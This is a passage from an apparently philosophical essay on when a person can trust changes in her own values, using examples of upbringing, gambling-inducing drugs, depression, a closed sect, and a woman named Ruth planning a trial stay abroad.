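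That last standard is severe if people apply it to everything. Most of us would have different political or religious views if we had grown up somewhere else, but few of us think we should therefore abandon our own. A more reasonable response is to lower our confidence in them and look for reasons that would also persuade someone with a different upbringing.

Drugs that can cause compulsive gambling fail the test, at least for the patient's later opinion of gambling. The feeling that a stimulant is helping calls for similar caution. But the present self isn't always the better judge. A severely depressed man may feel that nothing is worth doing, and expect that treatment would make him care about his friends and his work again. By his present values, he would gain little. He still has reason to trust the change if he knows that depression dulls people's interest in things, and that patients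 who recover can usually explain why they are glad they changed, in terms he would once have accepted.

He has to reach that conclusion with a mind that the illness may have impaired. The test always has this weakness, because a person must assess the process with the decision procedure she already has. A member of a closed sect may distrust universities because the sect has taught her to. She can compare the accounts of people who left and people who stayed, but she will still have to decide whom to believe.

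Ruth can make her decision easier by going abroad for six months before she gives up her flat. Before leaving, she could write down which changes in herself she would welcome and which would worry her, such as no longer calling her friends. After six months she may think the list naive. If she can explain what she has learned that shows it was naive, she has some reason to side with her new view. If she can only say that she no longer cares, she should be slower to give up the flat.
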